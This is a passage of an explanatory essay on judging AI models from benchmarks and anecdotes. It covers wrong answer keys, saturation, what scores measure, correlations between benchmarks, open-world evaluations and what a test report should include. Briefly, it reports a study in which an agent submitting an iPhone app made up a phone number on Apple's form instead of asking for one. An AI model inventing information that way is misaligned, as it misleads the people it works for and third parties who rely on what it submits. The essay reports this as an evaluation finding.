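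Benchmarks also contain wrong answer keys. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath in June 2026 was unusually large, but not unique. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, and tested eight models on both versions. The models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had contained errors.

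Errors in answer keys can spread, because people often build new benchmarks from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looked for these errors using 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks. The method relates the results on each question to the ability of the models that answered it. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had the wrong label. This kind of audit needs many models and many questions. A wrong key distorts a benchmark score slightly, but it invalidates an anecdote about one riddle, and there may be no other results to expose the error.

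### When a test is too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can hardly distinguish between them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. In 27 of them, at least one company's model had reached 80%. Fifteen of the other 25 had come out in 2025, so developers may not have had time to reach that score on them.

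*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that uses a simplified version of Epoch's method for combining benchmarks, shows how saturation loses information. It assumes that

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest at a score of 50% and nearly flat at the ends. At a score of *s*, its slope is *a* × *s* × (1 − *s*), which is 0.25*a* at 50% but only 0.0475*a* at 95%. If the scores are equally noisy at both points, the uncertainty about the model's capability is therefore about five times as large at 95%.

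In the post's example, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 places a model on Epoch's capability index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it only to within about 4. These figures are rough because, according to the post, real scores tend to be less noisy near 0% and 100%. The problem is more extreme with a single puzzle, which can't show which model is better if every current model solves it or none does.

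### What does a score measure?

Even an accurate score may not measure what people think it does. *Line Goes Up?* argues that even if FrontierMath's problems require deep insight from a person, a model may not need it, because only the final answer is graded. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, used a forgotten preprint as a shortcut.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) raise a similar doubt about three benchmarks of paid digital work. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a very high score wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job.

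The units of a test score are also unclear. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

### In defence of benchmarks

Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford makes a good case in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks are talking about different uses of the same number. A score can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", meaning that it may measure a model's ability inaccurately but still show correctly which of two models is better.

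Koyejo's main evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, researchers made a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and existing systems' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old one. But the systems that did best on the old pictures also did best on the new ones. The correction to FrontierMath likewise changed language models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged.

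Koyejo doesn't claim that the order always holds. If one company trains its models for a particular test more than its rivals do, its models can rank above better ones. A compass also doesn't help with a decision that depends on the level, such as whether a system is safe enough to release. Koyejo says such a decision needs a score that meets the higher standard of a certificate, and nobody yet knows how to build a general certificate for systems that people can use for almost anything.

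People who post that an AI has solved a "bulletproof" puzzle often want to establish that it has reached a certain level of ability, as in "AI can now reason." A benchmark can reliably rank models without showing whether any of them has reached that level. But benchmarks can provide some evidence about generality, because researchers can check whether models that do well on one test also do well on very different ones.

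Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models, and finds a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything (a "deep" world), or they may have many separate abilities, with scores rising together only because developers work on all of them at once (a "contingent" world).

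An anecdote is much stronger evidence of general ability in the deep world, where a model that solves one unfamiliar kind of puzzle will probably be good at other things too. In the contingent world, the developer may just have added puzzles of this kind to the training data.

Correlations alone can't show which of these explanations is right. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Both explanations predict this, since newer models have had more work done on everything. Zhu then predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. Using three factors worked slightly better than using one with the best prediction methods, but worse with another type of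 method. The scores are therefore mostly, but perhaps not entirely, one-dimensional.

A test is more informative when developers haven't trained their models for it. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), models have improved at its puzzles from an undisclosed game, even though developers seem unlikely to have trained them on that game. This suggests that at least some of the improvement carries over to new tasks. Epoch still considers it an open question how far the improvement carries over to tasks that are less like the training or harder to grade.

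*Line Goes Up?* not only criticised benchmarks but also concluded that language models "lack robust reasoning capabilities", and doubted that the new reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, had changed this. Part of its evidence was that models did much worse when researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic questions. Those results are test scores too, but the essay examined them less critically than it did high scores. It also reported that accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points for some models but by only 17 for o1-preview, which suggests that reasoning models were already less easily distracted.

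The essay called for independent checks on novel problems before anyone accepted that reasoning models had improved so much. Models have since passed such checks, including puzzles posted after the models' training ended and open mathematical problems with computer-checked proofs. The essay was largely right that a benchmark score shows little by itself, but this didn't justify such a low opinion of the models.

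### What anecdotes do better

An anecdote can refute a claim that no model can do something, and it can also cover tasks that are too long, expensive or messy for a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues call careful studies of this kind "open-world evaluations", and they make the best case for learning from a single example.

In their own study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The project cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

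People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. An automated benchmark might have counted any of these obstacles as a failure.

The researchers also found that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, a behavior they hadn't set out to test. Apple accepted the app anyway, so they discovered this only when they read the agent's logs. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown the made-up number, or that the app's sound switch did nothing.

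One successful app doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend reporting pass@k or the success rate for a given budget where possible, and they warn that results can vary more between runs of one agent than between different agents. But Apple didn't need an exact success rate to start preparing for a flood of apps from AI agents. The researchers told the company about their results four weeks before publishing them. A benchmark with hundreds of submissions would have taken longer, cost much more, and burdened Apple's reviewers.

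Anecdotes are also a good source of hypotheses. The car wash question led to Li and colleagues' paired questions, and Kelly and colleagues' exam began with mistakes shared on social media. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture at a team meeting and asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models scored only around 40%. The test covered just one piece of furniture, but it suggested the same weakness in visual reasoning that the exam showed six months later.

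In each of these cases, the anecdote was useful because somebody followed it up. A tester who finds a surprising success or failure can write ten new questions that should give the same result if the suspected explanation is right, and ten that should give a different one.

### What a report should include

Even professional testers can't always explain why their results differ. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings, but couldn't identify which ones mattered because testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature.

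Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) is a good example of how to describe a test. It gives the full prompt, the scoring rule and the version of every extra Python library available to the model. It also says that a model can use at most a million tokens per problem and has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

Someone posting about a single riddle doesn't need that much detail, but readers can't weigh the result properly without knowing:

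- the exact prompt, including any examples, hints or standing instructions
- the full name of the model, its reasoning setting and the date, because a company can change a service without renaming it
- whether the model could search the web, run code or use other tools
- how many times the tester tried this question, how many other questions they tried, and when they had planned to stop
- the answer key, and whether the tester fixed it before asking the model
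- whether the question, its answer or its trick had appeared online, and whether anyone had already typed it into a chatbot
- which variants the tester tried, and the result of each one
- who marked the answer, and whether anybody else checked it against the model's full reply
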